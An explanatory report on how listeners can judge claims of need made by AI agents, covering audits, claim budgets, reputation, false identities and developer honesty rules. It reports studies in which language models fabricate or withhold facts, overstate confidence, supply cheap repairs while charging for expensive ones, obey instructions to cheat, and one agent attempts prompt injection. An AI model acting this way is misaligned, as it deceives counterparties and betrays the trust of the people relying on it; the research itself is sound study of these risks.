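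The false dialysis records worked because of a rule meant to make the score fairer. Dialysis cleans the blood and distorts the measurement of creatinine, which is part of the score, so the rule replaces the measured value with a fixed high one for any patient who has had at least two sessions in the past week. A doctor could therefore raise a patient's score by falsely recording dialysis, without tampering with the blood test. A laboratory's digital signature would not have exposed a manipulated sample either, because the laboratory would have accurately measured whatever it received.

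Hunold and colleagues say that the scandal contributed to a fall in organ donation in Germany. The lies may therefore have harmed patients across the country, including those whose doctors had reported honestly.

### Language models with a few checks to spend

Mahmud and colleagues tested how language models handle claims when they can check only some of them. In their game, MixTalk, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. The sender chooses which facts to state, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive message. The receiver can make two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24, and then estimates the score of every fact.

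The receiver can check only half of the facts. In the insurance story, the facts it cannot check include how urgent the treatment is and how badly the condition limits the patient. The larger version adds the patient's account of hardship. This makes MixTalk one of the few experiments to mention hardship, though hardship there is only a label on a randomly drawn number.

A sender wants the receiver to estimate some facts accurately and others too highly. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's reward, and the sender loses the whole reward if a fully reliable check contradicts any claim. The receiver's reward rises with accurate estimates and falls with each check. The researchers wrote five sets of rules for each size and combined them with the three stories to make 30 variants. Five models played both roles against one another, and each pairing played 90 rounds at each size. The table gives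 the average results for the 12-fact version.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi was the best sender and a weak receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. But GPT-5-mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both, so these five models are weak evidence for a general rule.

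All five models estimated the facts about equally well, so the good persuaders were not especially gullible either. The weak receivers lost points mainly because they spent too much on checking. GPT-4.1 mini was as accurate as GPT-5-mini but spent nearly four times as much on checks.

This kind of waste may be fairly easy to reduce. The researchers told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each fact and suggested a limit on its checking. In the 24-fact version, Grok's checking costs fell by about 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. The gain in the smaller version was under 1%.

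Kimi did well in the 12-fact version partly by making false claims about facts that the receiver could check. Receivers caught it more often in the 24-fact version, where they had more checks. Grok made about as many false claims but was caught far less often. GPT-4.1 mini left out many facts but made almost no false claims, and it earned only 0.06 less than Kimi as a sender. Gemini shared the least and gave weak reasons for what it did share, which made receivers more suspicious.

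To test the effect of checks, the researchers had Grok send claims to GPT-5-mini under two other sets of rules. When claims were free and the receiver could not check anything, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped fabricating but left out the unfavourable facts. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate with none.

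Checks therefore led Grok to withhold information in many cases where it would otherwise have lied, which helps a listener only if the listener asks what is missing. The comparison covers just one pair of models. Grok may also have left some things out simply because it had to pay for its claims in the standard game but not in the version without checks.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) reports more reassuring results for random checks, but its evidence that the checks deterred lying is weak. One GPT-4.1 agent, the trader, proposed trades to another, the risk manager. The trader gained V from an approved trade and lost L if a check exposed a breach of the risk limits. Apart from a small adjustment for the effort of writing an explanation, the paper's condition for honesty is the audit rule with u = 0, so checks must catch a share V/(V + L) of lies.

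The risk manager checked 30% of proposals. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, the rule requires checking 33%, and with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1 it requires 67%. By that rule, 30% was too few to deter lying in either case, yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades, respectively, broke the limits. Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of checks, but in their main experiment the share stayed below 1% even when the risk manager made no checks. GPT-4.1 was apparently unlikely to lie in this role anyway, though an agent trained to win might behave differently.

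### Paying for accurate reports

A listener that can pay claimants as well as fine them can reward accuracy directly. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for groups of six AI agents. Each agent proposes an answer to a question and states its confidence from 0 to 1, and a coordinator uses the two answers with the highest stated confidence. An agent that benefits when the coordinator picks its answer has a reason to overstate its confidence.

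The models readily exaggerated their confidence to get selected. When the researchers told each agent that it would benefit from selection, while keeping its answer and evidence the same, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request. Of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating, 96% did so. When the researchers added a standard accuracy score, which deducts the square of the error, confidence still rose by 0.070, and 52% of the agents exaggerated enough to pass the cut-off.

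The accuracy score fails for much the same reason as the sharp cut-off in Li and Qiu's model. An agent that overstates its confidence by 0.1 loses only 0.01 points, but ranking in the top two may be worth far more.

In Zhou and colleagues' solution, the coordinator takes back whatever an agent gains from being selected and charges it for any loss it causes by displacing a better answer. The coordinator also audits agents at random and gives each audited agent a payment that depends on whether its answer was good and how accurate its stated confidence was. If it audits one agent in ten, it multiplies these payments by ten, so that the average payment is the same as if it audited every agent. Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent does best to state its true confidence if it cares only about its average payoff in the current round.

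In a further test, the agents had a tool that calculated the payoff from each possible report. With the accuracy score alone, their reports differed from their private estimates by 0.325 on average. The full system cut this to 0.014. A simpler version, without the charge for displacing others, did slightly better at 0.007. But the full system was more robust when the payoff calculations contained errors. Wrong reports then changed the selection 11.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the simpler version.

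A listener could not easily use this system for claims of need. The coordinator has to know what selection is worth to an agent to take that value back. When an agent asks for help, the listener doesn't know what the help is worth to the agent's principal and is trying to find out. Taking that value back would also defeat the purpose of helping.

Rare audits with large payments also make the payments unpredictable. When the coordinator audited 10% of agents, payments varied 15 times as much as with full audits in one setting and 30 times as much in the other. It audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. A family with one urgent claim cannot absorb these swings the way a company that runs thousands of agents can.

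### Honest claimants who fail a check

The audit rule assumes that checks are always right. In practice a record may be out of date, or the checker may mix up two people with the same name. Let d be the chance that a check exposes a lie and f the chance that it wrongly fails an honest claim. An honest claimant now loses u + P whenever a check goes wrong, and lying doesn't pay if

q ≥ g/[d(u + g + P) − f(u + P)]

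Suppose checks expose 90% of lies but also fail 5% of honest claims. The table shows how often the institute must check the scientist who needs 20 hours and might claim 60, and what happens if every claimant is in the same position and claims honestly.

| Fine | Claims to check | Honest claimants punished, per 1,000 | Loss for each | Average loss per honest claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 38 | 20 hours | 0.8 hours |
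| 40 hours | 46% | 23 | 60 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 340 hours | 12% | 6 | 360 hours | 2.1 hours |

A larger fine lets the institute save money by making fewer checks. It then wrongly fines fewer honest scientists, but each pays so much more that honest scientists lose more in total.

When checks deter everyone from lying, all the people who fail them are innocent. If 10% of claimants lie anyway and the fine is 40 hours, a third of the people the institute punishes are innocent. A failed check is therefore weaker evidence of a lie when lies are rare. An institute that counted everyone who failed a check as a liar would conclude that it needed even harsher fines.

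A second check before any punishment can spare most honest claimants who fail the first. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, both wrongly fail an honest claim only 0.25% of the time, and together they still expose 81% of lies. With the 40-hour fine, the institute has to check 49% of claims instead of 46%, but it punishes only about one honest claimant in 1,000 instead of 23. Asking the same hospital twice won't help if it has lost the patient's file, because both checks will make the same error.

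A claim can also be false without being a lie. After the German transplant scandal, the laboratory at Leipzig's university hospital began to check every liver score. Over six years it examined 7,270 scores and found that doctors had wrongly reported dialysis in 30 cases. Correcting these entries lowered the median score in those cases from 33 to 22.5, a large change for someone waiting for a liver. Hunold and colleagues found no deliberate misreporting. In the 22 cases where the laboratory results did not fit with dialysis, the doctors had made mistakes filling in the order. In most of the others, the patient had received dialysis that did not meet the official definition.

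Doctors made the opposite mistake, failing to report dialysis, in only four cases, but far fewer patients were on dialysis than not. They failed to report it for about 0.7% of the roughly 560 scores with dialysis, and wrongly reported it for about 0.4% of the roughly 6,700 scores without. These rates fit honest error better than a habit of exaggeration. However, the doctors knew that the laboratory would check, and Hunold and colleagues were judging their own hospital.

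AI agents also make false claims unintentionally, as Claude did when it invented a house move to excuse a slow reply. Penalizing such errors can still help if it leads agents to check their facts just before making a claim, which the agents in the vending-machine simulation seldom did. But a penalty large enough to deter fraud would be too harsh for most unintended errors.

Even without a faulty check, listeners can wrong honest claimants by disbelieving them. In MixTalk, GPT-5-mini earned the most as a listener but doubted true claims more than any other model did. Weighted by importance, about 40% of the claims it disbelieved were true. The measure is strict, since an estimate just one point away from the claim on the five-point scale counts as disbelief. Still, a company that chose its listening agent by average payoff would have picked the model most likely to doubt an honest claimant.

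Agents that can't make checkable claims may do worst. Bańka and Chudziak's risk manager followed a rule to reject borderline trades that came without checkable claims, unless the reported risk was comfortably within the limits. Every borderline trade in the experiment was actually within the limits. The risk manager approved more than 96% of these trades when the trader could attach checkable claims. When the trader couldn't, the risk manager approved about 9% if it made no checks and none if it checked every proposal.

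MixTalk's rules suggest a way to limit the harm from faulty checks. The receiver can use the results of unreliable checks when it estimates a fact, but only a fully reliable check triggers the penalty. Similarly, an institute could reduce a grant when a record is doubtful, but fine scientists only for lies it can prove. An honest scientist whose record was wrong might then get too few hours, but would not also owe a fine.

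## Budgets for claims, repeated dealings and reputation

A listener that hears from the same claimant many times can encourage honesty without checking any claims, by limiting how often the claimant may report high need. In 1982 Robert Townsend studied risk sharing between a person with an unsteady income and one with a steady income. He noted that the two come close to the best possible arrangement if the first may report a bad period only a limited number of times. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, extended the idea to a very wide class of decisions that depend on private information.

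Suppose the scientist in the computing example needs 80 hours in half of all weeks and 20 hours in the rest. The institute grants 80 hours when the scientist's agent says "high" and 20 when it says "low", but over ten weeks the agent must say each word exactly five times. The scientist always gets 500 hours in total, and the agent can influence only when they come. If it says "high" in a week when the scientist needs 20 hours, it gains 60 spare hours. It must then say "low" in a week when the scientist needs 80, which leaves 60 hours of work undone. Spare hours are worth less than necessary ones, so the agent does best to save "high" for weeks of real need.

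The reasoning that made "water matters more to me than firewood" credible also applies to weeks. The agent gains nothing by exaggerating the scientist's overall need, but it has good reason to say truthfully which weeks matter most.

The budget itself produces some false claims. A run of ten weeks may contain seven with high need, and the agent must then report two of them as low. On average, about 1.2 claims must be false in a run of 10 rounds, and about 4 in a run of 100. The number is roughly 0.4 × √K for K rounds, so the share of false claims falls from 12% over 10 rounds to 0.4% over 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the share shrinks towards zero in general. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one of the bounds in the original paper but confirmed that conclusion.

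Needs usually arise one week at a time. An agent that tells the truth until one of the two words runs out makes the same number of false claims on average, but they all come at the end. If the first five weeks all bring high need, the scientist gets 20 hours a week for the rest of the period, regardless of need. The method also relies on patience, and someone who faces eviction this month has little reason to save a claim for next year.

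Budgets could also help agents that haggle over many similar deals. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, the seller's cost is equally likely to be any of five values, and so is the most the buyer would pay. Each side must report each of its values in exactly a fifth of the deals, and they trade at the midpoint of their reports whenever the buyer's is higher. As the number of deals grows, the share in which they correctly decide whether to trade approaches 100%, though no voluntary arrangement could guarantee the correct decision for a single deal. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version that approaches 100% much faster.

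A seller whose costs happened to be high in nearly every deal would lose money under this rule, so each side may withdraw after seeing the results. But it has to cancel all the deals or none, because a seller that could cancel them one by one might lie about some of its costs and then drop the deals that turned out badly.

### When the budget doesn't fit

To set the budget, the listener has to know how often a claimant's need is really high. Suppose the institute lets each agent claim high need in 50 weeks out of 100. That suits most scientists, but one has a demanding project and needs 80 hours in 80 of the 100 weeks. That scientist's agent must report 30 of those 80 weeks as low. More rounds won't help, because the budget is too small for that scientist.

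Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) worked out how large such errors can get in *Quota Mechanisms*. One of their real examples is an American welfare programme that pays a family cash assistance for at most 60 months in total. Another is a doctor whose quota fixes how many patients may receive each of three medicines. With 200 patients, chance variation leads the doctor to give the wrong medicine to at most 10% of them on average. If the quota sets one medicine's share a percentage point too low, up to 2% of patients get the wrong medicine, even in a very large practice.

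The error can be larger than the mistake in the quota because one false report may force another. An agent that has used up its "high" reports may call a high week "medium" and then have to call a medium week "low". Even so, Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no other method without payments offers a better guarantee.

The listener could let claimants state their own frequencies, but claimants would be tempted to say that their need is always high. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) gets around this by promising each person only what they would get if everyone's needs varied in the same way as theirs. Suppose three people share a good that only one of them can have in each round. Someone who always values it at 8 can count on a third of that, or 2.67 per round. Someone who values it at anything from 2 to 14, with the same average of 8, can count on 3.67 because they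 can take it in rounds when they value it more.

An honest person can secure this much even if the other two conspire against them. But the guarantee doesn't give anyone a larger share for being needier throughout, and without payments it is worth little until a very large number of rounds have passed. For the person who can count on 3.67, Csóka's formula guarantees nothing in runs shorter than about 240 rounds, and only 2.72 per round in a run of 10,000. Csóka expects that better techniques could reduce this loss.

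### Limits on claims that cost nothing to make

A carefully written plea is weaker evidence of need once AI can write it, but a budget works however little effort each claim takes. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post their papers, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions had nearly doubled in two years. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, asks what such a limit achieves besides cutting the numbers. Suppose the value of each paper is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an author submits the best K of M papers. Their average value is then

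1 − (K + 1)/[2(M + 1)]

For two submissions, this is 0.86 if the author has ten papers to choose from and 0.93 if AI raises the number to twenty. The calculation assumes that the extra papers are as good as the rest, but even poor ones would not lower the figure, because the author can leave them out.

Authors only have to rank their own papers, and they seem to be much better at that than at judging them on an absolute scale. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, though the true rate was about 25%. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. People who plead for help may also overrate their need but know which of their problems is worst.

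Lawford also compares the limit with a fee that cuts submissions by the same amount. If the fee deters everyone equally, it works better than the limit, because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four. The limit works better once people differ enough in how much a fee deters them. In the simplest version of the model, when authors may submit two papers out of ten, a standard deviation of 15% of the average deterrent effect is enough. People in need surely differ by more than that in what they can afford.

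### Bidding for food with artificial money

A claimant with a budget of artificial money can also show how much more it wants one thing than another. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has used artificial money since 2005. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, describes the one it replaced in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016).

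The charity used to set each food bank a target based on the poverty and population of its area. It offered each truckload to whichever food bank was furthest below its target. A food bank that refused a load lost its turn, just as if it had accepted. A pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of peanut butter, and the charity didn't know what food banks had already received from local donors. It offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which had a warehouse full of them. Asking food banks what they wanted wouldn't have solved the problem, because they would have had no reason to turn anything down.

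Under the new Choice System, each food bank receives an allowance of "shares", which is larger where the charity's poverty measure shows greater need. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. At midnight the charity redistributes the shares spent that day, using the same need-based formula. Food banks can save shares but can't buy them with dollars, so being good at fundraising doesn't help. Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017) explains that a food bank stops receiving shares once it has saved a certain number. Bids can also be negative, so a food bank can earn up to 2,000 shares by taking a load nobody wants.

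Many directors feared that a market would favour larger and better-off food banks. One told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Several rules were meant to address this concern. Smaller and needier food banks can borrow shares without interest when a popular load costs more than they have, and repay the loan from at least half of their later allowances. Between 2009 and 2011, 12% of winning bids used this credit. Small food banks can also split a truckload with others or ask the charity to bid for them.

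In the published version of the study, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the change made the food worth 21% more to food banks, or $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds. The system was still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

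Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, estimated food banks' needs from their bids between 2014 and 2017 and simulated the old queue. By this estimate, the Choice System helps food banks as much as 32.7% more food would, and 87.9% of them are better off than under the queue. In the old queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept any load, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. Only 36% of the total gain comes from letting food banks show how much they want a load, while 48% comes from offering many loads at once.

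The bids show what each food bank needs and when, but Feeding America sets the size of each food bank's budget from its measure of poverty. For hardship that the measure misses, such as that caused by a factory closure, the designers set up a committee of food bank directors that could raise a food bank's allowance by up to half for as long as three years. The committee had to judge ordinary claims of need, with the usual problems of doing so.

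### Credit for past lending

When claimants supply the shared resource themselves, those who lent their share earlier may feel entitled to have it back. Suppose three laboratories each put one computer into a pool. Laboratories A and B want two computers every week for three weeks. C wants none in the first two weeks and six in the third. A common rule divides the computers as evenly as possible each week and ignores the past. A and B then get 1.5 each in the first two weeks, and all three laboratories get one each in the third. Over the three weeks, C gets a total of 1 and A and B get 4 each, although each laboratory wanted 6.

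Zahedi and Freeman (2026) propose in *Credit Fairness* that laboratories that lent resources earlier should have priority later. Under their rule, LendRecoup, C gets all three computers in the third week, so each laboratory ends up with 3.

This gives the laboratories a new reason to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that under any rule that treats all participants alike, wastes nothing and honours past lending in their sense, someone can sometimes gain by lying. In their example, a laboratory needs one computer in the first week but hides this need and claims to need none. The credit it earns brings it half a computer more in the second week and one more in the fifth, so it ends up with 4.5 instead of 4. But the laboratory would have to foresee the others' later demands to know that the lie would help, and under LendRecoup no lie brings any gain in the week it is told.

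Zahedi and Freeman also simulated 50 agents over 500 rounds, using 2011 demand records from a Google computing cluster. Under LendRecoup, no agent did worse than it would have alone. Under two rival rules that favour those who have received least so far, about 36% did worse, though usually not by much. The simulation did not test how agents would lie. LendRecoup also does little for a laboratory that is always short of computers, because it never has any to lend.

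### Help without accounts

Some people help one another without keeping accounts. Among the Maasai, who herd cattle in East Africa, partners in a relationship called *osotua* may ask each other for animals, but only when they are in need. The partner gives what they can spare and expects no repayment. This protects herders who suffer two droughts in a row, because they might be refused help the second time under a strict system of credits.

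Need-based help is easier to sustain when partners can see each other's circumstances, and Maasai herders can't easily hide their cattle. Claessens and colleagues reported in 2021 that people in experiments on need-based transfers cheated more when their resources were hidden. The finances of an AI agent's principal are usually hidden too, so agents that adopted the Maasai rule would need another safeguard against false requests.

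### Reputation among AI agents

A claimant may stay honest to protect its reputation. Suppose the institute's help is worth 10 hours a week to a scientist, and there is always a 90% chance that they will deal with each other again the following week. The scientist can then expect future help worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 hours. If the institute is certain to discover a lie and would then stop helping, lying leaves the scientist better off only if it brings more than 90 hours. If the chance of dealing again is 50%, a gain of just over 10 hours is enough.

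In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested whether reputation keeps AI sellers honest. In each market, four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer.

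In some markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. In some, they could verify which repair they had received, so a seller couldn't charge for the expensive one and supply the cheap one. The table compares AI sellers with no particular goal to people in a very similar experiment from 2011. It shows how often sellers chose the cheap repair for a big problem, and how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved.

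| What buyers could do | Inadequate repairs, people | Inadequate repairs, AI | Gain achieved, people | Gain achieved, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 100% | 13% | 47% |
| Recognise sellers | 64% | 87% | 14% | 78% |
| Verify repairs | 53% | 100% | 34% | 9% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 46% | 50% |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could recognise them, less again when buyers could verify repairs, and least when buyers could do both. The AI sellers cheated 87% of the time when buyers could recognise them but not verify repairs, and nearly all the time otherwise. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise their own payoff, letting buyers recognise sellers reduced the gain in the market without verification from 50% of what was possible to 19%.

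The AI buyers were partly to blame, because they chose mainly by price and didn't punish dishonest sellers, even though a buyer whose problem remained unsolved could work out that the seller had cheated. The sellers' instructions mattered much more than either safeguard. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, chose an inadequate repair for at most 13% of big problems in any of the four kinds of market.

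These results come from a single model about a year old. Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, so the results don't show what public ratings would do. The sellers were also cheating on repairs rather than inventing hardship, and invented hardship is harder to detect because it leaves no unsolved problem behind. A listener may notice only that a claimant reports an emergency every week. Ball and Kattwinkel describe earlier work by Escobar and Toikka that uses such patterns. Its statistical tests reject a series of reports that honest claimants would be unlikely to produce.

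### New names and copied agents

Budgets and reputations both fail if a claimant can easily get a new name. This is a particular problem with AI agents, because a principal can run many copies of the same program and may be able to open an account for each at almost no cost. Suppose the scientist, whose budget allows five "high" claims in ten weeks, registers two agents as if they belonged to different people. One says "high" in odd weeks and the other in even weeks. Both keep to their budgets, and the scientist gets 100 hours every week, whether or not the work requires them. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

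A claimant can escape a bad reputation or its debts by dropping its name and returning as a newcomer. In the example with three laboratories, A has borrowed one computer by the third week and so gets none that week under LendRecoup. If A could rejoin under a new name with a clean record, it would get one, and C would recover only two of the three computers it should have. Zahedi and Freeman avoid this problem by assuming a fixed set of participants. Feeding America largely avoids it too, since its members are known organisations with warehouses.

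People can also get around a budget without inventing anyone, by taking turns. ArXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so five co-authors who take turns could submit ten papers a month. Lawford reports that from January 2027 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit every listed author to three submissions a year, so taking turns won't help there.

Listeners can give newcomers less until the newcomers build up a record, which makes a new name less valuable. But this also hurts honest newcomers, including people who have never asked for help because they have only just come to need it.

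Another solution is to require a deposit, which the claimant loses if the listener catches it lying. In the reputation example, a deposit worth 90 hours would deter a stranger as strongly as the prospect of future help deters a regular claimant. Deposits are less effective against people who use extra names to get extra budgets. If nobody catches them, they get every deposit back and lose only the interest, which is €5 on a €100 deposit held for a year at 5%. A deposit also shuts out people who can't spare the money, unless someone else, such as a charity, pays it.

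Attaching the budget to the principal is usually better than attaching it to the agent, because all of a person's agents would then draw on the same budget, however many there were. This need not reveal who the person is. A digital credential could give them one lasting pseudonym for each listener, so that the institute would recognise a returning scientist but couldn't use the pseudonym to match its records with those of the scientist's landlord. The issuer would have to ensure that nobody got two credentials, and people could still lend or sell theirs. A family of five might also use five budgets for a single need.

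A principal can replace the model behind an agent, or rewrite its instructions, without changing the agent's name. The agent's record of honesty is then weak evidence about its next claim. A listener makes the opposite mistake if it catches one agent lying and stops trusting all agents that run on the same model, because it will turn away honest people whose agents were never told to lie.

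## The person behind the agent: who can lie and who is liable

When an agent makes a false claim of need, it may be lying, or someone may have lied to it. Suppose a tenant's agent falsely tells a landlord's agent that the tenant is seriously ill and needs €100 a month off the rent. The tenant may have told her agent that she was ill, and it passed this on in good faith. She may have ordered it to say she was ill. She may have asked only for the lowest rent it could get, and the agent made up the illness to get it. Or the agent may have made up the illness for no reason, or confused her medical notes with her sister's.

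Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls agents "susceptible to confabulation", meaning that they are prone to stating made-up things as fact, as Claude did with its house move. The agent receiving a true claim can also misreport it. For example, the landlord's agent might read that the tenant was ill last year and tell the landlord that she is ill now.

The landlord's agent may read the same sentence in all these cases. A model that refuses to lie will reject the tenant's order to do so, but will still repeat a lie it believes. A record of the tenant's conversation with her agent would show who first mentioned the illness, but not whether the tenant is ill.

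### What an honest agent can vouch for

Suppose everyone knows that a particular model never lies. When an agent running on it says its principal is ill, listeners can conclude that the agent believes this. But the agent usually believes it because the principal said so, which makes the claim only as reliable as what people tell their own agents. The more listeners trust the agent, the more its principal can gain by deceiving it.

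For example, suppose 50 of 100 principals have a need that €100 would meet and the other 50 have none. The listener can't tell them apart, so it pays every claimant the average need among claimants. The agents claim only what their principals tell them. If all the principals were honest too, each claim would bring €100, so a person with no need could gain €100 by lying to their agent. Suppose people dislike lying to different degrees, and the smallest gain for which each would lie is spread evenly between €0 and €200. Then about 37% of the people without a need lie, and the payment per claim falls to €73 because only 73% of claims are true.

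If everyone instead has a worse agent, which invents a need for half of the principals who report none, payments fall to €63. Only 16% of those without a need then lie, because each claim brings less money and the agent might claim a need for them anyway. Switching to honest agents therefore raises the share of true claims from 63% to 73%, but it more than doubles the number of people who lie.

Even a truthful principal may tell the agent very little. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade books for them. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) gives the number of participants as 201. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs on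 average. Random guessing would have got 22 or 23 right.

Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But it also found that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their participants, not how they traded. Hardship may be harder to convey than taste in books, since a listener wants to know how great a need is and how long it will last. Participants in Project Swap also had no obvious reason to mislead their own agents.

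An agent that knows so little will soon face questions it can't answer. If the landlord's agent asks how long the treatment will take, the tenant's agent can ask the tenant, admit that it doesn't know, or guess. A guess stated as fact may be a false claim that nobody intended. The agent can help the listener by saying how it knows each fact, because "she told me she is ill" is weaker evidence than "I have read the hospital's letter". If it has access to the tenant's email and calendar, it could also check her story before repeating it, though she decides which files it may see.

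### Cheating through a machine

Some people who would not lie themselves will let a machine do it for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task in which participants saw ten die rolls in private. Each reported roll earned them between 1 cent for a one and 6 cents for a six, so honest reports would bring 35 cents on average and ten sixes would bring 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a program to report them.

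| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Chose what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

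In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty under each way of instructing it was much the same.

The dial let people profit from false reports without specifying any. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a bargaining agent to "get me the best deal you can" is in a similar position if the agent then invents a hardship. But the program with the dial could increase profits only by misreporting rolls, whereas a bargaining agent can often get a better price honestly, so most people who ask for a good deal are probably not asking for lies.

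Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more of it from AI agents than from human ones. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed honest instructions. When the principal asked the models to cheat fully, by reporting the most profitable numbers regardless of the rolls, they obeyed about 95% of the time.

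The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing.

Participants reported that about 15 of every 100 sets of instructions in the die-roll task asked for full cheating. At these rates, models would carry out about 14 of the 15, and people would carry out between four and six. Replacing human agents with AI could therefore produce more lies even if principals didn't ask for more.

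Warnings made the models less obedient but usually did not stop all the cheating. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of the principal's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Developers can't write a separate ban for every hardship an agent might invent, but they could forbid an agent to state any fact about its principal's circumstances that did not come from the principal or a document.

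The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. But GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to warnings, so refusals may not increase with each generation. Neither task included a listener who could ask questions or doubt the answers.

Demand may also encourage developers to build dishonest agents. In a supplementary study, principals chose agents based on the agents' past reports. The principals preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

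### What developers ask of their models

A model that is honest with everyone will sometimes disappoint its own user. Anthropic accepted this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this rules out white lies and misleading selections of true facts. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests, and it may decline to reveal information.

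OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI framed the honesty rule in terms of the user, whom the assistant should not mislead by making false statements or withholding important facts. Someone on the other side of a deal had to rely more on rules such as the one against illegal activity. An invented illness could break that rule if it amounted to fraud, but an ordinary bluff about price would not. Both companies revise these documents, so the difference may not last.

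Published rules don't guarantee honest behaviour. The Claude Opus 4.7 seller lied to the other side about its lowest price for a loaf of bread. Anthropic could reply that its honesty rules cover sincere statements and not, for example, role-play that a user has set up, but that distinction would be little comfort to a buyer who paid too much.

According to Colliander, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a reasonable outcome. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company had reportedly explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal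 with one another.

Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. Some suspicion is justified. In one of the more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, an agent tried to extract private information by prompt injection, planting text for the other model to follow as an instruction.

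### Bluffs and false statements of fact

Lawyers, like AI agents, speak for people whose stories they can't fully check. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most US states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to others while representing a client. A lawyer may not repeat a client's story knowing it is false, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side.

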